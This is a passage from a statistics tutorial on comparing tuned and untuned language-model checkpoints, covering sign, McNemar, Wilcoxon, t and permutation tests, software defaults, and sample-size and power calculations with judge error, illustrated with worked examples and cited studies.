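When a judge compares two answers directly, the standard test is the sign test. It discards ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as the wins and losses. The calculation is the same as in the exact McNemar test, with wins in place of gained prompts and losses in place of lost ones. If a judge preferred the tuned model's answer on 4 prompts, the untuned model's on 1, and called the other 15 a tie, the p-value would again be 0.375. As before, the minimum is six verdicts that all favour the same model.

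Dropping the ties is correct for the p-value, but it hides how much the model changed. Four wins and one loss give a win rate of 80% among the decided prompts. Counting each tie as half a win lowers it to 57.5%, which is a much better description of a model whose answers are usually equally good before and after tuning. With 495 ties instead of 15, the win rate among decided prompts would still be 80% and the p-value still 0.375, although tuning would have made almost no difference. A team that reports a win rate should therefore also report the number of ties.

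Some evaluations don't allow ties, which makes the test less sensitive because the judge's arbitrary choices dilute the real preferences. Six wins, no losses and 14 ties give p = 0.031. If the judge had to pick a winner for those 14 prompts and split them evenly, the result would be 13 wins and 7 losses, with p = 0.26.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people which of two chatbot answers was better when the answers differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They kept ties as a separate response because they regard indifference as meaningful. They also asked eight language models to judge the same pairs in both orders, and even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the order changed. The rate may be lower on tasks where the answers differ more, but a verdict that depends on the order is no evidence for either checkpoint. It is better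 to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie.

### A gain on 20 items and no change on 1,326

Yang and Wang also published a result that matches the running example almost exactly. They tried a prompt that discourages guessing by deducting nine points for a wrong answer, awarding one for a right answer and giving zero for declining to answer. With this prompt, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of the 20 impossible beams, up from 15 with the ordinary prompt. It gained 4 and lost 1, so the difference was +15 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +37 and an exact p-value of 0.38. This compares two prompts for one model and involves no preference tuning, but the arithmetic is the same. The pass counts are higher than the team's 11 and 14, but this doesn't affect the p-value.

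The new prompt may still affect Fable 5.1, since the interval includes a gain of more than a third. On a set of 18 problems about spinning disks, the same prompt led Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to reject all 18 instead of 5.

Yang and Wang ran 40 of these tests, which makes the smallest gain that can be significant much larger. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next smallest by 39, and so on. The smallest p-value then has to be below 0.00125, which takes at least 11 discordant pairs that all point the same way. On 20 prompts, that is a gain of 55 points. Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 of the 18 disks to rejecting all of them, but this gain was not significant after the correction (p = 0.14), while the gain for Opus 4.8 was. A team that tests many checkpoints or categories on 20 prompts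 each is unlikely to get significant results after a correction like this.

A large p-value can also occur when there is good evidence that nothing changed. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect propaganda in Arabic and English text. They then continued training it with self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a frozen copy of itself that can see the correct annotations. On 1,326 Arabic test items, 6 predictions improved and 6 got worse, so the delta was zero and the exact p-value was 1.0.

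This result is convincing because, with 1,326 items, the interval around the delta extends only half a point in either direction. The p-value alone would not be convincing, because six gained and six lost on a set of 20 prompts would also give p = 1.0, with an interval extending 35 points in either direction. The set was also able to register a change, since the earlier fine-tuning had improved 579 predictions on the same items and worsened 179.

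The discordance rate measures the share of predictions that changed, which the delta does not show. If 200 predictions had improved and 200 had worsened, the delta would still be zero and the p-value still 1.0, but the model would have changed a lot. In fact, it gave the same prediction on 99.1% of the items. Kmainasi and colleagues found a likely cause. A cap in the training objective removed nearly all of the training signal for the words that state the label, and the weights hardly moved. Their result covers only the yes-or-no decision about propaganda, so the model's written explanations could still have changed.

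Twenty prompts can't provide evidence this strong. Even if two checkpoints had the same result on all of them, the true discordance rate could be as high as 14%.

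## Testing graded scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

A pass/fail test counts every gained prompt equally, whether the answer improved slightly or completely. Graded scores show how large each change was. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon proposed in 1945, ranks the changes by size and gives larger ones more weight. Because the weight depends only on rank, one enormous change can't decide the result alone.

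### The test step by step

Suppose the team with the vague requests tries a second judge on 12 of its held-out prompts. This judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10. Subtracting the untuned model's mark from the tuned model's gives these differences:

+1, +1, +1, 0, 0, +2, −1, 0, +1, +2, −3, 0

They add up to 4, so the delta is a third of a mark. The test then takes four steps.

1. Drop the zeros, which leaves eight differences.
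2. Rank the eight by absolute size, starting with the smallest. Five of them are one mark in size and share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets the average rank, 3. The two gains of two marks share ranks 6 and 7 and get 6.5 each. The loss of three marks gets rank 8.
3. Add up the ranks separately for gains and losses. The gains have $4 \times 3 + 2 \times 6.5 = 25$ and the losses have $3 + 8 = 11$.
4. Compare this split with every other way of assigning signs to the same ranks.

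The p-value is calculated by assuming that tuning made no difference. Each of the eight changes was then as likely to be a loss as a gain, so all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of signs are equally likely. The losses have a rank sum of 11 or less in 44 of them, and the gains do in another 44. The exact p-value is therefore 88/256, or 0.34.

With $m$ non-zero differences, the most extreme result is that all of them have the same sign, which gives $p = 2/2^m$. This is the same floor as for the exact McNemar test, so the Wilcoxon test also needs at least six non-zero differences to reach the 5% level. Beyond six, it tolerates some losses, provided that they are small compared with the gains:

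| Non-zero differences | Sum of all ranks | Highest rank sum for losses with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 0 |
| 8 | 36 | 3 |
| 10 | 55 | 8 |
| 12 | 78 | 13 |
| 15 | 120 | 25 |
| 20 | 210 | 52 |

These limits apply to data without ties. With eight non-zero differences, the result can still be significant if the tuned model has one loss and that loss is among the three smallest changes. The team's three-mark loss is the largest change, which by itself rules out significance.

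### Zeros and ties

Coarse scales produce many zero differences. Four of the team's 12 prompts dropped out because the judge gave both answers the same mark, and more would drop out with a judge that rarely uses more than three or four different marks.

They also produce ties, which change the probabilities in the last step. Printed tables for the Wilcoxon test are calculated for ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, without repeats. For eight differences and a rank sum of 11, they give p = 0.38 instead of the correct 0.34.

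Pass/fail scores are the extreme case, because every non-zero difference has the same size. In the running example of 20 prompts, the five discordant pairs all get rank 3, the rank sums are 12 and 3, and the exact p-value is 0.375, the same as in the exact McNemar test. The Wilcoxon test therefore adds nothing unless the judge's scale distinguishes large changes from small ones.

John Pratt objected in 1959 to dropping the zeros, because it can make a worse result look better. For example, 13 prompts might have score differences of 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18 on a 100-point scale. Without the zero, the p-value is 0.034. If the unchanged prompt had instead lost one point, the p-value would fall to 0.027, making the evidence for a gain look stronger. Pratt's remedy is to include the zeros in the ranking but leave their ranks out of the sums. The p-value then rises from 0.024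 to 0.027 when the unchanged prompt loses a point, as it should.

In the team's data, the four zeros occupy ranks 1 to 4 under Pratt's method, so every other rank rises by 4. The rank sums become 49 and 19, and the p-value falls from 0.34 to 0.27. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, describes Pratt's method as "more conservative", but here it lowers the p-value. Adding the same number to every rank makes the ranks closer in proportion, so a large loss counts for less and a small loss for more. The method is more conservative when the losses are small. If 6 of 12 prompts gain two marks, 2 lose one mark and 4 stay the same, dropping the zeros gives p = 0.031 and Pratt's method gives 0.078. A team has to choose between dropping the zeros and using Pratt's method before it sees the scores.

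### What the software does by default

SciPy's function drops zeros by default. It calculates exact p-values for up to 50 differences if there are no zeros or ties. If there are any, it goes through all the sign combinations for 13 or fewer differences and uses a normal approximation for more. According to SciPy's documentation, this approximation may be inaccurate when there are somewhat more than 13 differences.

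The running example has 20 differences, most of them zero, so the default gives the approximate p-value, 0.18, instead of the exact one, 0.375. Requesting the "exact" method doesn't help, because SciPy's exact calculation assumes that there are no ties. One solution is to delete the zeros first, which leaves five differences, and SciPy then checks all 32 sign combinations. If more than 13 differences remain, the user can request a permutation test, which works from the observed ranks. Even 20 non-zero differences have only about a million sign combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

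The p-value can also depend on the software version. SciPy used to switch to the normal approximation whenever any difference was zero, so the 12 judge scores would have given 0.31 in an older version and give 0.34 in the current one. The documentation for R's development version describes a better default for tied data, which is to calculate the exact p-value from the observed ranks when there are fewer than 50 values.

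Decimal scores can introduce another error. If a team averages several marks per prompt, two differences that should both be 0.05 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place because of how computers store fractions, and the software then ranks one above the other. In a four-pair example from the SciPy documentation, this changes a one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. The R Project (2026) addressed this in May by treating almost equal differences as ties by default. SciPy users have to round the differences themselves before running the test.

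### A significant gain with a negative delta

The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon test is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, so that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of that size. This is not the same as the delta being zero. The two are equivalent if the differences are symmetric around some value, because that value is also their mean. But tuning can easily produce lopsided changes, such as a small improvement on most prompts and a complete failure on a few.

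Suppose that, of 20 prompts, 15 gain one mark, 3 stay the same, and 2 fall from 10 marks to 1. The total change is $15 - 18 = -3$ marks, so the delta is −0.15. The Wilcoxon test nevertheless shows a significant gain, with an exact p-value of 0.033. The 15 small gains have an average rank of 8 and a rank sum of 120, while the two losses have ranks 16 and 17 and a rank sum of 33.

Both results are correct, because most answers improved but the average score fell slightly. Ranking the changes hides the size of the two failures, since a loss of two marks would have ranked the same as a loss of nine. More prompts wouldn't resolve the conflict. If tuning added one mark to 90% of prompts and took nine from the other 10%, the true delta would be zero, but the Wilcoxon test would become more likely to report a gain as the set grew.

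A significant Wilcoxon result therefore doesn't establish a positive delta. A team that wants a summary matching the test can use the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. For the 12 judge scores, this estimate is half a mark, while the delta is a third of a mark. The single loss of three marks lowers the delta more than it lowers the estimate.

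### Two tests of the delta itself

The paired t-test divides the delta by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. This distribution has wider tails than the normal distribution because a standard error calculated from few prompts is uncertain. For the 12 judge scores, the delta is 0.333 and the standard error is 0.396, so $t = 0.84$ and p = 0.42. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +1.2 marks.

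The t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be approximately normal. A small set with many zeros satisfies neither condition. If 4 of 20 prompts gain one mark and the rest don't change, the t-test gives p = 0.042, although four changes in the same direction would happen by luck one time in eight.

A sign-flip permutation test avoids this assumption. It keeps the size of every difference, tries all combinations of signs, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. The Wilcoxon test works the same way but adds up ranks instead of the differences themselves. Zeros don't affect the total, so there is no need to choose between Wilcoxon's and Pratt's conventions. For the 12 judge scores, 140 of the 256 combinations give a total of at least 4 or at most −4, so p = 0.55. This is higher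 than the t-test's value mainly because many combinations tie with the observed total. Counting those ties at half weight, as the mid-p version of McNemar's test does, would give 0.43.

A borderline result can be significant under one test but not another. SciPy's documentation includes an example from Wilcoxon's 1945 paper, the height differences between 15 pairs of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised maize plants. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, but the differences in the other two pairs were among the larger ones.

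| Test | 12 judge scores | 15 pairs of maize plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Wilcoxon, zeros dropped | 0.34 | 0.041 |
| Paired t-test | 0.42 | 0.0497 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | 0.55 | 0.053 |

In both datasets the losses are few but large, so tests that give more weight to the size of the differences produce higher p-values. With many small losses and a few large gains, the order of the p-values would tend to reverse.

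The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need for the same power. For normally distributed differences, the Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of $3/\pi \approx 0.955$ relative to the t-test, so in a large sample the t-test needs about 955 prompts to match the power of the Wilcoxon test with 1,000. The sign test has an efficiency of only 0.64. If extreme differences are common, the Wilcoxon test can be considerably more efficient than the t-test, and for symmetric, continuous distributions its efficiency never falls below 0.864. These figures are for large samples without ties, so they are only a rough guide for 20 prompts scored in whole marks. Still, they show that the Wilcoxon test loses very little power by using ranks, so power is not a strong reason to prefer the t-test.

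*NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems that recommends a test automatically. If the skewness of the differences is below 0.5 in absolute value, it recommends a test of the mean, and otherwise a test of the median. For differences that aren't skewed, it then runs a normality test and recommends the t-test if they pass. This procedure is risky for a few dozen prompts. A normality test on so few values will often miss a departure from normality, and the skewness rule can switch the team from testing the mean to testing the median. In the example with two collapses, the skewness is about −2.6, so the toolkit would recommend a test of the median. The median change is a gain of one mark, so that test would not reflect the failures that made the delta negative.

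If the team wants to make a claim about the delta, the sign-flip test on the mean is the best default for a small set. It is exact for any number of prompts if tuning has no effect on the scores, and it uses the same quantity that the team reports. The Wilcoxon test is better when occasional extreme marks are probably errors by the judge, but it still relies on the judge's scale to rank the changes by size. If only the direction of a change is meaningful, the sign test is appropriate.

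### When grades are better than pass or fail

A graded score is more sensitive than a pass/fail score when tuning improves many answers without moving them across the pass mark. This is likely when the quality being scored comes in degrees, such as the clarity of a summary, or when the untuned model already passes nearly every prompt.

The advantage depends on how consistently the judge scores. Suppose tuning adds half a mark on average, the true changes vary between prompts with a standard deviation of one mark, and the judge's random error on each answer has a standard deviation of $e$ marks. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 2e^2}$, because each includes the errors from scoring two answers. The t-test's sensitivity depends on the average change divided by this standard deviation, and the number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to the inverse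 square of that ratio.

| Judge's error per answer | Average change ÷ standard deviation | Prompts needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 marks | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 mark | 0.29 | 3 times as many |
| 2 marks | 0.17 | 9 times as many |

In the running example, where 20% of prompts are gained and 5% lost, the ratio for pass/fail scores is 0.31. If the same tuning produced both the pass/fail and the graded results, the team would do better with grades from a perfect judge than with pass/fail scores, but slightly worse with grades from a judge whose marks are typically off by one.

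The Wilcoxon test is not affected much by noise that is smaller than the real changes. Suppose 6 of 20 prompts gain two marks and the other 14 don't change, which gives p = 0.031. If the judge's inconsistency turns those 14 zeros into seven gains and seven losses of one mark, the p-value rises only to 0.039, because the spurious changes get low ranks. If the spurious changes are two marks each, they get the same rank as the real gains, and the p-value rises to 0.26. In both cases there are 20 non-zero differences, far more than the minimum of six, but 14 of them contain no information about the tuning.

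The team can estimate the error by having the judge score the same answers twice. The standard deviation of the differences between the two rounds, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, estimates $e$. A language-model judge set to give its most likely output may repeat its scores, so the second round should use differently worded grading instructions or another judge. Comparing the rounds will not reveal a bias that both share, such as a preference for longer answers.

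Using graded scores doesn't guarantee enough power either. Card and colleagues concluded that the most common design for human rating studies has too little power to detect small differences between models. They recommend simulating an evaluation many times under assumed effects and noise, and counting how often the chosen test gives a significant result. With data from a small pilot, the team could do this for both kinds of score before deciding.

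Pass-or-fail scoring is probably better for the vague requests, because the model either asks for the missing detail or it doesn't. A difference between 6 and 7 marks would mostly reflect tone, length and the judge's inconsistency. If the team wants grades as well, it should say in advance which score it will use to judge whether the tuning worked.

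## Calculating how many prompts a given gain requires

A team planning an evaluation can calculate how many prompts it needs to detect a given true gain. For pass/fail scores, the number depends on the significance level, the power, the true gain and the discordance rate. By convention, the significance level is 5% and the power is 80%, but the team has to choose the gain and estimate the discordance rate.

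### The formula for McNemar's test

With $d$ for the true delta and $q$ for the discordance rate, both as fractions, the number of prompts is

$$n = \frac{\left[z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{q} + z_\beta\sqrt{q-d^2}\right]^2}{d^2}$$

The constant $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power.

The square roots measure how much the per-prompt differences vary. Every difference is +1, −1 or 0, and a share $q$ of them are not zero. If the true delta is zero, their variance is $q$, so the measured delta has a standard error of $\sqrt{q/n}$ and is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true delta is $d$, the variance is $q - d^2$ and the measured deltas scatter around $d$. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, $d$ has to lie 0.84 of these slightly smaller standard errors above it:

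$$d = z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}} + z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

Solving this for $n$ gives the formula. Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*, compared several formulas with the exact power and found that Connor's was fairly accurate but usually gave slightly too many pairs. An older formula by Miettinen tended to give too few.

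| True gain (points) | Discordance rate | Prompts gained / lost | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6% / 4% | 1,960 |
| 3 | 15% | 9% / 6% | 1,306 |
| 5 | 10% | 7.5% / 2.5% | 312 |
| 5 | 20% | 12.5% / 7.5% | 626 |
| 5 | 30% | 17.5% / 12.5% | 940 |
| 10 | 20% | 15% / 5% | 155 |
| 10 | 30% | 20% / 10% | 234 |
| 20 | 30% | 25% / 5% | 57 |

These figures are all close to $8q/d^2$. Halving the gain quadruples the number of prompts needed, and doubling the discordance rate doubles it. For the same gain, a tuned model that changes few verdicts therefore needs fewer prompts than one that changes many, because fewer of its changes cancel out.

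Stricter conventions require more prompts. Power of 90% requires about a third more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that a team that runs 40 tests and divides the significance level by 40 needs about 2.1 times as many.

Kotawala also checked a slightly simpler version of the formula on real results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. For three pairs of models, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size from the questions both models had answered. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%. In simulations with 500 prompts, the chi-square and mid-p versions of the test had a median power of 79%, and the exact version had 76%.

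A team that uses the exact version should therefore add about $2/d$ prompts, an allowance that follows from the continuity correction. This comes to 20 extra prompts for a 10-point gain and 8 for a 25-point gain, close to the average of 7 that Fagerland and colleagues found.

If the number of prompts is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, which is roughly $2.8\sqrt{q/n}$. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested each condition on 500 held-out prompts. At a discordance rate of 20%, a single test on that many prompts can detect a true difference as small as 5.6 points. The study corrected for 408 comparisons, so its minimum detectable effect would be larger.

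### Calculators that answer a different question

Some programs take the same information in another form. G*Power, a free program for power calculations, requires the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. The odds ratio is the number of prompts gained divided by the number lost. For 20% gained and 10% lost, the user enters 0.30 and 2.

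NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* also uses this ratio. With the ratio fixed, a lower discordance rate increases the number of prompts because it reduces the delta. The table shows the opposite effect because it holds the delta fixed. If gains outnumber losses two to one and the discordance rate falls from 30% to 15%, the delta falls from 10 points to 5, and the number of prompts rises from 234 to 469.

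Other calculators assume that each model answers its own set of prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library whose quick power calculation does this. For pass rates of 55% and 65%, such a calculation gives about 375 prompts per model, while the paired formula gives 155 at a discordance rate of 20%. The library's slower simulation mode lets users specify how much of the difficulty the two models share.

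Multiplying an unpaired result by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores, can underestimate the number of prompts needed. Kotawala applied this correction to the results of five formulas and tools, for pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The right answer was 1,028 prompts, but three of the five corrected results were 515, because those formulas and tools use the variance of only one model's scores, and the difference between two models includes the variance of both. Calculating from the discordance rate avoids this problem.

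### Estimating the discordance rate

The team can estimate the discordance rate by running both checkpoints on a pilot set. The 20 vague requests produced 5 discordant pairs, or 25%, and at that rate detecting a true gain of 10 points takes 194 prompts. But the Wilson interval around 5 out of 20 runs from 11% to 47%, so the number required could be anywhere from 86 to 366. A pilot of 100 prompts with 25 discordant pairs would narrow this range to between 136 and 267. Planning with a rate from the upper half of the interval is safer, since running a few spare prompts wastes less effort than an inconclusive evaluation.

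The team can include the pilot prompts in the final test if someone counts the discordant pairs and reports only the total, without revealing which checkpoint passed each one. If tuning makes no difference, the total does not help predict how the pairs split between the checkpoints, so using it to decide how many prompts to add does not raise the false alarm rate. Once the team has seen the split, including the pilot prompts can raise that rate.

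Sometimes only the two pass rates are known, for instance from someone else's report. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for that case:

$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; q \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2$$

If the pass rates are 55% and 70%, the discordance rate (the share of prompts that only one of the two models passes) ranges from 15%, if no prompt goes from pass to fail, to 48%, if one model's result on a prompt doesn't help predict the other's. The 15-point gain therefore requires between 50 and 166 prompts. The discordance rate should be well below 48% for a model and its tuned copy, because they usually struggle with the same prompts.

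Old results on similar prompts can also replace a pilot. Card and colleagues compared 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. For pairs of models, the agreement rate on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the agreement rate on the test questions. This works only if both sets come from the same source and nobody trained a model on the validation questions.

### Choosing the gain to plan for

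The pilot's estimate of the delta is too imprecise to use in the formula. The estimate was 15 points, with an interval from −6 to +36. With a delta of 15 points and a discordance rate of 25%, the formula gives 85 prompts. But if the true gain is 5 points, 85 prompts have only about a 15% chance of detecting it, and the team would need 783.

The deltas used for planning also tend to be too high, because teams follow up encouraging pilots and abandon discouraging ones.

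A better choice is the smallest gain that would change a decision. If a gain of 5 points would be enough for the team to release the tuned model, the team should plan for 5 points even if the pilot showed 15. If it can't settle on one number, Card and colleagues recommend calculating the power for a range of possible effects.

Calculating power after the evaluation, from the measured delta, is no better. If the true rates matched the running example, the exact test would be significant on 9.5% of sets of 20 prompts. This figure is mostly another way of expressing the p-value of 0.375, which is why Card and colleagues advise against the practice.

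The measured difference can still help judge how likely a significant result is to replicate. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, two models Kotawala examined differ by 0.46 points, with a chi-square p-value of 0.049. If 0.46 points were the true difference, a fresh set of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take twice as many questions.

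### Formulas for graded scores

For graded scores, the corresponding formula uses the variance $v$ of the per-prompt differences:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,v}{d^2}$$

Miller splits $v$ in this formula into one part for the prompts and another for randomness in the answers, which matters when models answer each prompt several times. Kotawala calls Miller's formula unpaired, but $v$ already accounts for the correlation between the models.

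In his example, Miller assumes a variance of 1/9 and no randomness in the answers. Detecting a difference of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 then takes 969 questions, which is why he recommends at least 1,000. The variance of 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error in his example of pairing and should be 1/12. This correction lowers the requirement to 727 questions.

The recommended 1,000 prompts is still on the low side for pass/fail scores. The variance of their paired differences is $q-d^2$, so a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a discordance rate of about 11%. At a rate of 15%, detecting a 3-point gain takes 1,306 prompts.

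For the 12 prompts that the second judge marked from 1 to 10, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.37 marks. Detecting an average gain of half a mark would take 59 prompts. Twelve differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about 30 to 170 prompts if the differences are approximately normal.

The Wilcoxon test has its own formula, which Gottfried Noether published in 1987:

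$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{3\left(p' - \tfrac12\right)^2}$$

Here $p'$ is the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum. If tuning has no effect, $p'$ is one half. For normally distributed differences with a mean of half a mark and a standard deviation of 1.37, $p'$ is about 0.70, and the formula gives 68 prompts. That is more than the 59 for the t-test, partly because Noether's simplified variance overstates the requirement for large effects.

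Noether's formula also assumes no zeros or ties. If both models get the same mark on a third of the prompts and the test drops those prompts, 68 must remain, so the full set needs about 102. $p'$ should then describe only the non-zero differences.

### Formulas for win rates

For win rates, the effect is the margin $\delta$ by which the true win rate differs from 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the standard approximation

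$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{4\delta^2}$$

which comes to $2.63/\delta^2$ for 90% power and $1.96/\delta^2$ for 80%. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 90% power takes 263 judgments. A win rate of 55% takes about 1,050.

These are all decisive judgments, because Lee discards ties. Once ties are included again, the formula agrees closely with the one for McNemar's test. If gains outnumber losses two to one, the win rate among discordant pairs is 67%, and 80% power requires 71 such pairs. If 30% of prompts produce discordant pairs, that means 236 prompts, compared with 234 in the table.

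Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments each, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. But 6 of those pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points takes 506 judgments to detect. On MT-Bench, 3 of 15 pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 3.7 points takes 1,878 judgments.

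Most of these pairs are different models, often of very different quality. A checkpoint and its tuned copy are probably closer in quality, so the prompt requirements for near-ties are more relevant to preference tuning.

Lee argues that curated prompts such as those in MT-Bench make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. When the same pairs of models appeared in both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena. Yet the typical margins in Lee's summary are no larger on MT-Bench, where the median is 28.5 points. Lee also proves that concentrating judgments on particular kinds of prompt can't substantially reduce the total number needed when the difference between the models is spread evenly over all kinds. It helps only when a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference.

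The paper advises collecting 30 to 100 pilot judgments and putting their margin into the formula. In its example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments gives a requirement of 731 judgments. But the Wilson interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. At 69%, about 73 judgments would be enough, and at 50% there is no difference to detect. The formula is sound, but the margin should be based on what improvement matters.

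### Finding the power by simulation

Formulas rely on approximations that may not suit a small set, an exact test or a judge whose marks produce many ties. The simulations that Card and colleagues recommend work for any test that a computer can run:

1. Choose the test, the number of prompts and the true effect, along with anything else that affects the results, such as the discordance rate.
2. Generate an artificial set of results at random from those assumptions.
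3. Run the test on it and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

In their worked example, a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. The new model alone therefore succeeds on 6% of items, and the old model alone on 4%. The simulated power is about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. The formula for McNemar's test gives slightly higher values, 29% and 81%, as one would expect if the simulation used a more conservative version of the test.

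The 500 items would be enough if the new model were 4 points better, or if the two models agreed on 97.5% of items. Either change divides $q/d^2$ by four, the first by doubling the gain $d$ and the second by cutting the discordance rate $q$ to a quarter.

Card and colleagues then applied this kind of analysis to GLUE, a collection of language tests. They estimated the minimum detectable effect for a new model compared with the best existing one. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, it was 1.62 points, while claimed improvements averaged 0.63 points. On WNLI, which has 147 items, it was 5.26 points, while claimed improvements averaged 1.72 points.

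They also compared predicted power with actual results on SQuAD 2.0. On the validation questions, 19 of 143 submissions beat the previous best model by enough to give at least 80% predicted power. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test questions, which is consistent with the prediction, compared with only 3 of the other 124.

### What 20 prompts can detect

Suppose that tuning truly gains 20% of prompts and loses 10%, for a delta of 10 points. The table gives a requirement of 234 prompts. For a set of 20, the power of the exact test can be calculated directly by going through every possible number $m$ of discordant pairs:

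$$\text{power} = \sum_{m=6}^{20} \binom{20}{m}\,0.3^m\,0.7^{20-m} \times P(\text{significant gain} \mid m)$$

The sum starts at six discordant pairs because the exact test can't be significant with fewer, as would be the case for 42% of all sets of 20. With six discordant pairs, all six have to be gains for a significant result. Each is a gain with probability 2/3, so all six are gains 8.8% of the time. The chance that all are gains falls to 5.9% with seven pairs and 3.9% with eight. Adding up all the cases gives a power of about 4.5%.

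A team running this evaluation with the exact test would miss a real 10-point gain 21 times out of 22. The mid-p version of the test roughly doubles the power, to 9%. The exact test would need a true gain of about 37 points to reach 80% power, even if tuning never made the model fail a prompt it had passed before.

The rare significant results also exaggerate the gain. A gain on 20 prompts must be at least 30 points to be significant, so every significant gain is at least three times the true gain of 10 points. The significant gains average 35 points, which gives an exaggeration factor, or Type-M error, of 3.5. This factor is the average size of the significant results divided by the true effect. The measured deltas average 10 points over all possible prompt sets, so they are unbiased as a group. The exaggeration comes from considering only the significant ones.

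A significant result can also point in the wrong direction, which statisticians call a sign error or Type-S error. In this example, about 1% of significant results would be losses. The share is much higher when the true effect is small compared with the noise:

| Prompts | True gain (points) | Discordance rate | Power | Exaggeration factor | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
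| 20 | 2 | 30% | 1% | 17 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 1% |
| 500 | 2 | 10% | 25% | 1.9 | well under 1% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 10% | nearly 80% | 1.1 | almost none |

The powers and exaggeration factors in the last two rows come from Card and colleagues' worked example. A simulation can estimate both kinds of error with little extra work, by recording the size and direction of each significant result.

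Readers who see a significant 35-point gain on 20 prompts should therefore expect a smaller gain on new prompts, unless they have other reasons to believe the tuning had a very large effect. Developers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance to publish the delta and its interval whether or not the result is significant.

### Allowing for judge error

The calculations so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a model's true pass rate is $p$, the judge passes a share $p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$ of its answers. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

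$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{true}} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8 points on average. A judge that decides at random has sensitivity and specificity that add to 1, so the measured gain is zero on average, whatever the true gain.

Judge errors also create false discordant pairs. If both models give equally good answers, misjudging one of them makes the prompt look like a gain or a loss. The next table shows the combined effect for a true gain of 10 points and a true discordance rate of 20%. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge good and bad answers and that its errors are independent.

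| Answers misjudged | Measured gain (points) | Measured discordance rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20% | 155 |
| 5% | 9 | 26% | 247 |
| 10% | 8 | 31% | 376 |
| 20% | 6 | 39% | 853 |

A judge that grades one answer in ten wrongly more than doubles the number of prompts needed. The increase is smaller if its errors affect both answers to the same prompt. If it grades both answers wrongly on 10% of the prompts, the discordance rate stays at 20% and 243 prompts are needed.

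If a pilot used the same judge, its discordance rate already includes the false discordant pairs, so the team only has to shrink the planned delta. To detect a true gain of 10 points with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the team would enter 8 points and the pilot's discordance rate. It can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts that includes enough passes and fails.

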